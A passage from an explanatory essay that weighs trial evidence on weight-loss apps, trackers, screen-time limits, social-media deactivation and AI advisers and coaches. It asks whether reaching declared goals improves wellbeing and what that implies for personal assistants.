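Pujia and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of people give up weight-loss apps within a short time. In the trials they reviewed, as many as 62% of participants dropped out, though three trials had no dropouts. Trackers do a little better. Finkelstein and colleagues cite US market research in which more than half of the people who had bought one no longer wore it, and a third had stopped within six months. They suggest that a tracker soon stops giving its owner new information. For example, someone who walks about 6,000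 steps every working day knows that after a fortnight.

How many people quit makes a great difference to what "works" means. Suppose 100 people get an app. Twenty keep using it and lose 4 kg each, while the other 80 stop and lose nothing. If people without the app also lose nothing, then:

average effect = (20 × 4 kg + 80 × 0 kg) / 100 = 0.8 kg

The app's developer could truthfully advertise that its regular users lose 4 kg, but a health service that gave the app to everyone should expect an average loss of 0.8 kg. The smaller figure is the intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone assigned to a treatment, including those who stopped using it.

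The pooled figure of 1.32 kg has the same ambiguity. Nearly everyone may have lost a little, or a third of people may have lost 4 kg and the rest nothing. An assistant that suggests an app in January doesn't know which kind of user it is talking to, so the average is its best guess. By March it can ask whether the user still opens the app. If the user hasn't opened it for weeks, it would be a mistake to keep praising the app because it works on average.

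Trials can also overstate the effect by losing track of the people who quit. Suppose that 40 of the 80 quitters never come back to be weighed. The remaining 60 people lost 80 kg between them, or 1.3 kg each, so the app looks over 60% better than it is. Careful researchers try to estimate the missing weights. In the IDEA trial, about a quarter of participants had no recorded weight at two years. When Jakicic and colleagues estimated the missing weights by a second method, the difference between the groups shrank from 2.4 to 2.0 kg.

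Good results among people who keep using an app don't show that the app caused them. Pujia and colleagues describe a study in which 53% of people who used an app every day lost at least 5% of their weight in 12 weeks, compared with 20% of people who rarely used it. But people may open the app more often because they are losing weight, and avoid it when they are gaining, so the figures could look much the same even if the app had no effect.

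### Who takes part, and what the app competes with

Everyone in these trials volunteered, and many had to show some determination to get in. For the IDEA trial, 4,164 people answered the recruitment advertisements and 471 ended up in the study. Finkelstein and colleagues charged an entry fee of S$10 to deter people who were only slightly interested. Someone who mentions a goal to her assistant in passing has done much less to show that she means it, so the trials may overstate how much the same techniques would help her. They could also understate it if the volunteers were motivated enough to make progress anyway, but that seems less likely given that most people quit their apps.

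Many apps were also compared with little or no other help. Pujia and colleagues included four trials that compared an app with no treatment. Three found significant weight loss, and the fourth had only 20 participants. Of the three trials in which the comparison group got standard nutritional advice, two found no significant difference. An app may well be better than nothing but no better than a leaflet and a conversation with a dietitian. This matters less for an assistant whose user wasn't going to see a dietitian.

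In almost all of these trials, people knew whether they had the app. This is hard to avoid, but it can affect what they report, and in some trials participants weighed themselves and sent in the number. Older pedometer studies had a related problem because the device meant to make people walk more also counted their steps, so wearing it for more hours a day raised the count even if they walked no further. Finkelstein and colleagues avoided this by measuring activity with a separate sealed sensor, and their results are more modest than the enthusiastic reviews suggest.

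The IDEA trial shows how far self-reports can differ from results. At two years, the device group reported cutting 544 calories a day and the website group 374, yet the device group had lost less weight. The difference in reported calories may be chance, but if the researchers had relied on the questionnaire and never weighed anyone, they might have thought the device was helping. An assistant usually has only its user's reports, and if she says her running is going well, it will probably believe her.

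## Does reaching a declared goal make life better?

Suppose the user's reports are accurate, and by June she is running three times a week. Her assistant has helped her reach her goal, but her life may be no better than if she hadn't started running. She may be fitter and calmer, or she may feel just as she did in January and have three fewer free evenings a week. Researchers who run trials of apps and trackers mostly can't distinguish these outcomes, because they measure only results like weight and step counts. Many also don't account for each participant's goal. If two people each lose eight pounds, one hoping to lose five and the other ten, only the first has reached the goal, but both add the same amount to the average.

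How much it matters whether reaching a declared goal makes life better depends on why an assistant should pursue the goal. If the reason is respect for the user's judgment, the assistant should pursue her goal even if reaching it leaves her no happier. But an argument that she will be better off needs evidence that people benefit from reaching the goals they declare.

### People who make progress are happier

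*Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being* (Klug and Maier, 2015) combined results from 108 groups of people and found a correlation of 0.43 between successful goal pursuit and subjective wellbeing, which is strong for this kind of research. Someone whose progress is one standard deviation above average tends to report wellbeing 0.43 standard deviations above average.

The link was stronger when researchers measured progress towards a goal than when they measured whether people had attained it. If that reflects an effect of progress itself, the runner may benefit more from the months when she is improving than from reaching her goal. The link was also stronger when the wellbeing questions matched the content of the goal. Someone who keeps a resolution about work may be noticeably happier with her job but only slightly happier with her life overall.

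Not every study finds a link between goal progress and well-being. Pomaki, Karoly and Maes describe the earlier evidence as inconsistent in *Linking Goal Progress to Subjective Well-Being at Work*. Among the 172 nurses they followed, progress on work goals was not directly associated with job satisfaction or emotional exhaustion.

Some of the correlation may also come from how life satisfaction is measured. When asked how satisfied they are with their lives, many people answer partly by considering how their goals are going. A runner who has just missed three weeks of training could rate her life lower for that reason alone, even if her days have been pleasant.

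### Happier people may simply get further

A person in good spirits has more energy for a run after work, and is probably less inclined to give up after a bad week. Wellbeing could therefore cause progress. Bücker et al. (2018) cite an analysis of many studies in which psychological wellbeing and job performance had an average correlation of 0.37. Suppose that people's wellbeing in January has the same correlation with their progress by June, and a correlation of 0.7 with their wellbeing in June, because cheerful people tend to stay cheerful. Even if progress did nothing for anyone, progress and June wellbeing would then be correlated:

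0.37 × 0.7 ≈ 0.26

That is more than half of Klug and Maier's figure. The true share could be larger or smaller, because the 0.7 is an assumption and some of the 0.37 may come from success at work making people happy.

Kennon Sheldon, a psychologist who studies personal goals, and a colleague followed the same people over a semester. Participants who made progress on their goals became happier, both over five-day periods and over the whole semester. This rules out the possibility that they had just been happier from the start. But a light workload could have given some students both more time for their goals and a better mood. Participants with stronger social and self-regulatory skills also made more progress, and those skills may well help in other parts of life.

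### Goals held for one's own reasons

Participants in the semester study gained most from progress on goals that fitted their own needs. Sheldon and fellow psychologist Andrew Elliot developed this finding into a theory of self-concordant goals, which people pursue for their own reasons rather than because someone else wants them to or the situation seems to demand it.

According to the self-concordance model, people put less effort into goals they feel pushed into, so they make less progress, and the progress they do make improves their well-being less. Success at a goal they see as their own can also help people choose another such goal, so the gains may build on each other. Much of the supporting evidence is correlational, so it may instead be that contented people find it easier to see their goals as their own.

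Still, this is a reason for the assistant to ask why the user wants to run before it starts reminding her. If she took up running after a remark from her sister, the theory predicts that she'll struggle to keep it up and, if she succeeds, will enjoy it less. Persistent reminders might make this worse by adding more pressure.

Wellbeing is related to what people aim for as well as why. Bradshaw et al. (2022) combined 105 studies with 70,110 participants and compared intrinsic aspirations, such as close relationships and personal growth, with extrinsic ones, such as wealth, fame and good looks. Intrinsic aspirations had a correlation of 0.24 with wellbeing, while extrinsic ones had almost none (0.02). But when extrinsic aspirations dominated a person's other aims, the correlation was −0.22. So wanting to be rich seems fairly harmless unless it dominates a person's other aims. These figures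 don't show what happens when people achieve their aims, only how wellbeing relates to holding them. A goal like running could also serve either kind of aim.

In Stieger's trial of a personality-change app, people reported changing the traits they had chosen. Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley's *Changing for the Better?* (2016) examined whether such changes make people happier by following people who wanted to change but weren't using an app. Those whose traits moved in the direction they wanted also tended to report rising wellbeing. But one common wish is to become less anxious, which more or less by definition means feeling better. The result is therefore weaker evidence that people would be happier after reaching other goals, such as becoming tidier.

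### When letting go is better

A torn ligament might also put the runner's goal out of reach. In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), Carsten Wrosch and colleagues found that people who could more easily let go of such goals and take up new ones tended to report higher wellbeing. A 2020 meta-analysis by Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath found that quality of life was more strongly linked to taking up new goals than to letting go of old ones.

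This evidence is also correlational, and people with more money and better health may have more goals to turn to. But it fits the earlier example of the injured runner who comes to love swimming. An assistant that stored "run three times a week" and kept bringing it up would prolong a disappointment she could otherwise get over. It would do better to help her find something else she wants to do on those evenings.

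It is hard to know when a goal is unattainable. If a surgeon tells a runner never to run again, her running goal is unattainable, but missing three weeks of training in a busy month doesn't show that. An assistant that suggests giving up too readily may talk her out of a goal without her ever learning that she could have reached it.

### Letting a coin decide

To test whether changing their lives makes people happier, researchers would ideally choose at random who changes. The economist Steven Levitt came close to this in *Heads or Tails* (2020). He set up a website where people struggling with a decision picked a question from a list or wrote their own, and a simulated coin toss gave them an answer. He surveyed them two and six months later. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,134 about going on a diet, 630 about joining a gym and 431 about signing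 up for a running event.

Surprisingly many people did what the coin indicated. About half would have done so by chance if they had ignored it, but in an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) found that 63% had done so after two months. For decisions that outside raters considered important, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, the share was 56%.

Because chance decided who got which answer, Levitt could compare everyone assigned a change with everyone assigned the status quo, whether or not they followed the answer. On important decisions, those assigned a change were happier six months later. He concludes that people may be too cautious about big life changes.

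The estimate for those who actually changed is more delicate. If 56% of people follow the coin, 56% of one group make the change and 44% of the other do, a difference of 12 percentage points. To get the effect of changing, Levitt has to attribute the whole difference in happiness to those 12 points:

effect of changing = difference in average happiness / 0.12

If the first group were 0.1 points happier on a ten-point scale, the estimated effect of changing would be about 0.8 points. Any distortion is multiplied by the same factor. If a few people who had quit their jobs and regretted it stopped answering surveys, the estimate could be far too large. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six months. He considered such biases at length and thinks they are unlikely to have distorted the happiness results badly.

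Most of the goals that people mention to an assistant are among the decisions that raters in Levitt's study considered less important. These include dieting, joining a gym, breaking a bad habit, quitting drinking and entering a running event, though the raters counted quitting smoking as important. In 2016 Levitt reported that the less important decisions generally had no measurable effect on later happiness. The published version reports only suggestive evidence of an effect, weaker than that of the important decisions but in the same direction.

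However, people assigned a change were more likely to say later that they had decided correctly, whatever the size of the decision. A dieter might therefore be glad she dieted but be no happier. Her diet would pass Sunstein's test, since she judges herself better off. Someone who cares about how her days feel would want more evidence that the diet had helped.

Levitt's volunteers also differ from the runner in that they were undecided. The study shows what happens when such people get a push towards change, but most people who declare a goal in January have already decided. The study may apply better to a user who asks her assistant whether to take up running at all.

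### Limits that people set for themselves

Screen time is a better test of declared goals, because many people say they want less of it and their phones record whether they succeed. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured the same people's desire to cut their screen time, their phone use and their wellbeing. Their main results cover 1,933 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits on any app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately. The surveys encouraged this group to set limits matching their ideal screen time, but this was optional.

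Twelve weeks after the limits became available, 78% of people still had at least one strict enough to restrict their usual use. Time on six tempting kinds of app, including Facebook and YouTube, fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About half of those minutes went to other apps on the phone. The gap between people's actual and ideal use shrank by 0.23 SD, and they reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to the phone. They were also more likely to say that their phones made their lives better.

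Yet their subjective wellbeing rose by only 0.04 SD, even though they had declared a goal, got help they chose, and moved towards what they wanted. That rise could easily be chance, and the result is compatible with anything from a tiny loss to a gain of about 0.10 SD. Klug and Maier's finding about matching questions may explain the small change, since the clear improvements came on questions about phones.

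Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of those apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD. Nearly all of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression showed no significant change. The trial therefore gives people some reason to expect that scrolling less will help them concentrate, but little reason to expect that it will make them happier.

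The people who had most wanted to restrict their phone use, and those with the most signs of addiction, benefited two to three times as much as the others. This supports acting on declared goals, because it suggests that the help suits the people who ask for it. But the measure of benefit combined wellbeing with several questions about phone use, so their wellbeing alone may not have risen two to three times as much.

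### Stronger restraint

Perhaps 22 minutes a day is too little to matter. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a more drastic change, asking 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, leaving only calls and texts. Half were to start at once and the other half two weeks later, so that the second group could serve as a comparison.

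Average screen time in the first group fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. Subjective wellbeing improved by 0.46 and mental health by 0.57, while neither changed in the group still waiting. People also spent more time exercising, outdoors and with others in person, which might explain part of the improvement.

These figures are not in the same units as the others. Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the SD of people's changes, which is usually smaller than the SD of their scores. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the conversion is:

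0.46 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 0.36 SD

A direct comparison of the two groups gives a similar result. When researchers texted participants to ask how they felt at that moment, those with the block rated their mood 0.33 SD higher than those without it. That difference is still several times the effect of self-set limits.

The block may not have caused all of this improvement. Only 266 people set up the app, and only 119 kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. On the same before-and-after measure, wellbeing improved by 0.50 among those 119 and by 0.45 among everyone analysed. The difference should have been far larger if the block caused the improvement. Others may have benefited from blocking for a few days, or people may have felt better because they expected to. A third of the participants also dropped out before the last survey, and those who did had worse mental health at the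 start.

Castelo and colleagues also report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of wellbeing, mental health and attention. That is only slightly more than the 87.5% we would expect if each of the three had an independent, even chance of rising or falling.

A much larger study found much smaller effects. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), academics and researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, ran two trials before the 2020 US election, one with 19,857 Facebook users and the other with 15,585 Instagram users. In each trial, one group could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, while the comparison group could earn $25 by staying off for the first week. At the end, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

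Those who left Facebook scored 0.060 SD better, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. The Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested. An effect of 0.060 SD would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy have an average effect of 0.27 SD.

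The table puts these trials side by side.

| What people did | Change in use per day | Effect on wellbeing or mood |
|---|---|---|
| Set their own limits on apps | 22 minutes less on six kinds of app | 0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Earned money for using six kinds of app less | 56 minutes less on those apps | 0.09 SD |
| Deactivated Facebook | 37 minutes less on Facebook, 9 minutes less on all apps | 0.06 SD |
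| Deactivated Instagram | 20 minutes less on Instagram, little change on all apps | 0.04 SD |
| Blocked mobile internet | About 140 minutes less on the phone | 0.33 SD |

People who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, so leaving didn't free up their evenings. A user who wants to scroll less in order to read or see friends should probably plan what she'll do instead, and an assistant could be more useful by helping her make that plan than by counting the minutes she scrolls.

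The averages may also hide differences between people. Instagram deactivation improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, and for everyone else the effect was less than half as large. Facebook deactivation seemed to help people over 35 more than younger users. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, so the results are tentative. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, and the trials recruited people willing to deactivate their accounts for money, who may not have wanted to use social media less.

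Analyses of smaller experiments disagree. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled 32 trials and found that wellbeing improved by 0.17 SD. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, which covers 35 experiments, found an improvement of 0.36 SD, with large differences between studies and a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.63. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) looked only at people who gave up social media completely and found no significant effect across ten studies. The lower estimates seem more believable because the effects in the largest trials were so small.

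Cutting down may work at least as well as quitting. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them an hour less each day. Both groups felt better than people who changed nothing, but four months later the benefits were larger and steadier among those who had only cut down.

### Goals that someone else chose

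The evidence is less encouraging for limits that people didn't ask for. Psychologists at Carleton University asked young adults, who were spending nearly three hours a day on social media, to limit it to about 30 minutes. Only 10% of the 346 people in the limited groups who provided later data managed this for even one week, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being*. In a further study, the psychologists raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half of the participants assigned to cut back didn't meet the target on any of the 21 days. Their wellbeing was no better than that of people who carried on as usual.

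Hardly anyone kept the limit, so these studies can't show what keeping it would have done. They do show that a daily reminder achieves little when the goal isn't the person's own. Andrea Howard, who led the work, says there is no reason to expect such limits to help young adults who aren't especially motivated to change.

In the *Digital Addiction* trial, by contrast, most people set their own limits and kept them for weeks. Their limits were also milder and the software enforced them, so choice was not the only difference. Still, little evidence supports an assistant proposing a screen-time target to someone who never mentioned wanting one.

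### What reaching a goal can cost

Some people reach their goal and feel worse. In *Psychological Changes following Weight Loss in Overweight and Obese Adults* (2014), Sarah Jackson and colleagues followed older adults in England for four years. Those who lost at least 5% of their weight were physically healthier by some measures, but they were more likely to have developed a depressed mood than those whose weight stayed the same. The researchers accounted for illness and upsetting events, which can cause both weight loss and low mood, but they couldn't rule out every such cause, and depression can itself reduce appetite. In trials of weight-loss programmes, mood has tended to improve, although participants also get support and attention. Jackson's result is therefore a reason to ask dieters how they are feeling, but not a strong one for discouraging them from dieting.

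*The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), by the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin, reports six experiments with everyday activities such as walking and reading. Measuring how much people did led them to do more but enjoy it less. Etkin argues that a count draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel like work. Measurement could also make people less inclined to continue the activity once the measuring stopped.

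Monitoring can help people reach their goals, as Harkin and colleagues found, while also making the activity less enjoyable. The loss of enjoyment should fall mainly on activities that people already like. Someone who dreads every run has little enjoyment to lose and may be glad of the count, whereas someone who walks in the evening to clear her head could find that tracking the walk keeps her from doing so. Most of the experiments on enjoyment were short, so they don't show whether people get used to being measured. If the user comes home happy from her runs, the assistant may do best not to bring up her distance unless she asks.

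Sleep trackers can make sleep worse by causing people to worry about it. In 2017 Kelly Baron and colleagues described patients whose pursuit of perfect sleep data seemed to be worsening their insomnia, and named the condition orthosomnia. A few cases can't show how common this is, but an experiment gives firmer evidence that sleep feedback itself has an effect. Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave people with insomnia made-up feedback on how they had slept, and those told they had slept badly felt less alert and in a worse mood during the day. An assistant that tells an anxious user her sleep score was poor could therefore make her day worse than the night alone would have.

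Calorie counting carries the most serious risk. In 2017, Cheri Levinson and colleagues asked people with eating disorders about a popular calorie-tracking app. Most had used it, and many of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. Surveys of students have also linked tracking to symptoms of eating disorders, but people who already worry about food are more likely to start counting calories, which may explain part of the link.

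Samantha Hahn and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2021 to separate the two explanations. They assigned some undergraduate women to track what they ate with an app for about a month, and found no increase in the risk of eating disorders compared with women who didn't track. They had deliberately recruited women at low risk because giving a calorie counter to anyone else would have been hard to justify. The trial is reassuring about a month of tracking for low-risk women, but it doesn't show how tracking affects someone with a history of anorexia. She may ask for a calorie target in the same words as anyone else, so the assistant has to ask about her history before giving her one, and she may not answer truthfully.

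## What trials of AI advisers and coaches have found

Unlike a calorie counter, an AI adviser can ask a user about her history with food. If she says her knees hurt, it can suggest swimming instead and explain why. This might make it more useful than apps and trackers, but also riskier, because people may act on its advice without checking it. Researchers have run randomised trials of ordinary chatbots and of coaching programmes built around AI. The results differ for people's bodies, behaviour and wellbeing.

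### Twenty minutes of personal advice

The trial closest to everyday advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each person picked health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. In eight groups, GPT-4o advised people on the topic they had picked, and in the ninth it chatted with people about their hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report how they felt and whether they had followed its advice.

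Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. GPT-4o also made suggestions in about four in ten of its replies to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. The first figure therefore partly reflects a general willingness to try a chatbot's suggestions. But people weren't much more careful when the stakes were high. More than 60% of those who got advice with serious consequences said they followed it, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. Nobody checked these reports, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

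Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into a single score. The table shows how much more one group improved than another, with the plausible range in brackets. All the differences are small if the score has a standard deviation of about one, as combined scores of this kind usually do.

| Comparison | Straight after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
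|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Followed the personal advice against did not | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed the hobby advice against did not | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse at first than the group who had talked about hobbies, as might be expected after 20 minutes on the problem. By the follow-up, the difference had gone. Three quarters of those who had discussed a problem had acted on the advice, but on average they were no better off than the hobby group.

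In the second row, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but they had already improved more by the end of the conversation, before they could have acted on it. They were probably more motivated or having a better month. The third row supports this explanation, because people who followed tips about their hobbies showed at least as large a gain, so the link doesn't seem to depend on solving a personal problem.

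The trial doesn't prove that following the advice was useless, though. Suppose it really did raise a person's score by 0.11. Only 16 more people in every hundred followed advice in the personal groups than in the hobby group, so the effect on the group's average would be:

0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02

The trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. The results rule out a large average benefit from the advice with fair confidence, but they don't rule out a modest benefit for the people who used it.

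### When the adviser knows more about you

The researchers gave GPT-4o different instructions for each of the eight advice groups. They independently varied whether the instructions stressed safe practice, asked for concrete steps, and included personal information (the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem). Neither stressing safe practice nor asking for concrete steps made a reliable difference to how many people followed the advice or how they felt afterwards.

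Giving the adviser personal information slightly raised the share of people who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. At the follow-up, people whose adviser had this information scored 0.05 higher on wellbeing than people whose adviser didn't. They scored no higher than the hobby group, however, so personalisation seems only to have offset a small negative effect of discussing problems.

An assistant with months of stored conversations has far more information about its user than GPT-4o had in this trial, and Luettgau and colleagues think the effect on behaviour could be larger in ordinary use. If so, an assistant that has stored a runner's January resolutions may be better at getting her to run, but the trial gives little reason to think she would be happier for it.

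The advice was mostly harmless. A second model screened every reply, and without that screening 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen something potentially harmful. Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on a short measure of depression or anxiety, with similar rates in every group. People who are in a crisis or who talk to a chatbot for hours every night might fare differently.

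The trial has some larger gaps on the question of declared goals. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether advice from GPT-4o is better than none. Each person had one conversation, with a model that OpenAI has long since surpassed. Most importantly, participants brought a problem, and nobody asked GPT-4o to help them keep to a goal over the following weeks. That is a different kind of help, because a person who wants to run three times a week usually already knows what to do.

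### An AI programme against a human coach

Coaching trials come closer to that kind of help. In 2025 Mathioudakis and colleagues published a year-long trial in the medical journal *JAMA*. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) had described the plan for it. The 368 participants were overweight and had prediabetes, which means blood sugar that is high but below the diabetic range. Half were referred to an AI-led programme and half to one led by a human coach, who met them remotely every week for 16 sessions and then less often.

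*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* describes the AI programme as a phone app and a digital scale, with lessons, personalised recommendations and notifications that adapted to the user. It was closer to a sophisticated weight-loss app than to a conversation with ChatGPT.

Participants counted as a success if, after a year, their blood sugar was below the diabetic level and they had lost at least 5% of their weight. They could also qualify by losing 4% and exercising for 150 minutes a week, or by lowering a standard blood-sugar measure by 0.2 percentage points. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review that includes the trial, gives success rates of 31.7% for the AI programme and 31.9% for the human coaches. The AI programme could plausibly be up to 8.2 percentage points worse, which was within the margin the researchers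 had agreed to treat as "no worse".

A second review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, breaks the results down. In the AI group, 16.9% lost at least 5% of their weight, compared with 20.0% in the coached group. Among those whose blood sugar started in the prediabetic range, 26.9% in each group lowered it by the required amount. The AI group exercised more, typically about 210 minutes a week compared with 174 in the coached group, although both groups varied widely. More people also started the AI programme (93% against 83%) and finished it (64% against 50%).

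It's odd that more people finished the app programme than finished with human coaches, but no more of them succeeded. Human coaches may do more for each person who stays, which would make up for the people they lose. Or the extra people who stuck with the app may have been using it without much effort. Either way, an app has the advantage over a weekly appointment of being available at any time, and for many people the realistic alternative to an app is no coach at all. The trial had no group without a programme, so it can't show how many of the 32% would have succeeded on their own.

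### Adding a language model to an app

Two smaller trials tested what a language model adds to support that people already have. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, gave every participant a chatbot that read their food diaries and reported on their calories and nutrients. For one group, it used fixed templates. For a second group, a small language model reworded the messages to vary them. The third group also got counselling from a model that the researchers had trained on a large collection of dietary struggles and supportive replies. If someone said they ate under stress, for example, the model would restate what they had said, offer comfort and suggest a next step.

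The 81 people who finished the seven weeks got no consistent benefit from either addition. The group with counselling moved 3.3 percentage points closer to its calorie targets, compared with 0.6 points for the group with templates, but the difference could easily be chance. Of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, one was statistically significant, which is about as many as you would expect by chance with a 5% threshold. Mood didn't differ significantly between the groups. The counselling group used the chatbot on more days, but the chatbot also offered them counselling every Friday. In all three groups, people sent less than half as many messages in the last week as in the first.

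Before the trial, 20 people compared pairs of messages for the researchers. They preferred the reworded message in about 65% of cases and found it more natural in 72%. These judgments, which are very like the ones preference training relies on, did not predict whether anyone would eat differently.

Language models may still be able to help people diet, despite this result. The model was small even for 2024, the chatbot often misread people's messages, and the counselling didn't use the food diaries. Some participants found the advice generic or even counterproductive, as when one reply presented snacking as a way to fuel the body. The trial also had fewer than 30 people in each group, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

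The paper *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a more capable exercise coach built by Stanford researchers. Its chatbot follows an established counselling programme and uses motivational interviewing, in which the coach draws out a person's own reasons for changing instead of telling them what to do. It also helps users write their weekly plans and sends them encouraging notifications. For four weeks, 54 people used either this app or a version without the language model. Both versions let them set goals, plan, track their activity and watch a garden grow on their phone as they progressed.

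Both groups, with and without the language model, became more active, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. The language model gave no clear advantage in activity, even though people who had it spent more than five times as long in the app. But it did change their attitudes to exercise. They reported enjoying it more, believed more strongly in its benefits, took a broader view of what counts as exercise, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal.

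Jörke and colleagues suggest that such attitudes could help people keep going for longer. That is plausible and would matter a lot for a goal with no end date, but four weeks is too short to test it. They designed the study mainly to learn how people use such an app, and didn't expect it to settle whether the language model makes people more active. Some of the increase in both groups may also have come from joining a study and wearing a tracker.

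The table sets the results side by side. A dash means that the trial has no main result of that kind.

| What the AI provided | What the comparison group had | Physical results | Behaviour | Wellbeing and attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | A chat about hobbies | – | More people followed advice | No lasting difference |
| A diabetes prevention programme | A human coach | About equal | More exercise, more people finished | – |
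| Reworded messages and diet counselling | The same chatbot with fixed messages | – | No consistent difference | No significant difference |
| An exercise coach | The same app without the coach | – | No clear difference | More enjoyment and self-compassion |

In every row, the comparison group also had help. An app with goals, plans and reminders already does much of what a coach does, and language models have so far mostly failed to improve on it in weight or sensor-measured activity. A simple tracker might serve the runner about as well as a conversation if she only wants to run more, but Bloom gives some reason to prefer the conversation if she dreads running and scolds herself for every run she misses.

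### Talking to a chatbot every day

A user who relies on an assistant for a personal goal may talk to it daily for months. The most direct test of that kind of use comes from France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their sample of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The experiment had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

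The people who talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and reported feeling more depressed. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. But they rated the conversations as pleasant, so a developer who only asked users after each chat whether they had enjoyed it would have missed these problems.

The three economists' plan for the experiment, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), left open whether the effects would be good or bad. Talking to AI might help people put their worries into words and feel supported, or it might keep them dwelling on their problems. It might give them the confidence to see more of their friends, or it might replace seeing them. The results fit the worse possibility in each case. Fréget told *Fortune* that a conversation with AI may in some cases reinforce a grievance, leaving someone a little less inclined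 to go out or call a friend.

The effects were all harmful, but not necessarily large. The researchers planned a sample big enough to detect a change of about 0.06 SD, which is as small as the benefit of leaving Facebook. Participants reported how often they had talked to AI, and the researchers never saw the conversations. The suggested topics included goals, feelings, experiences and concerns, but nobody knows how many people discussed their goals. Because the comparison group had no daily task, part of the harm may have come from brooding on one's life every day rather than from talking to AI.

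A Canadian trial, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, followed 296 students in their first semester at university for two weeks. Some texted daily with a chatbot, some with another student chosen at random, and some kept a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot improved students' mood, but only those who texted another student became less lonely, even though the chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did. One explanation is that a person who talks to a chatbot has no chance to be kind in return.

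*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Chatbots designed to provide company relieved loneliness, and the relief recurred over a week of use. The studies can both be right if talking to a chatbot comforts people for an evening but, over a month, replaces time with friends. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four countries, only partly supports this idea. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, but this was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the clearer finding was that people who felt disconnected turned to chatbots more.

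Results for heavy users are also hard to interpret, because loneliness can lead people to chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and socialised less, as MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* notes. But participants chose how much to use it, so this part of the study is no better than a survey at showing whether the heavy use or the loneliness came first.

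### Taking the assistant away

One way around this is to take AI away from some people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared touched on relationships or personal reflection.

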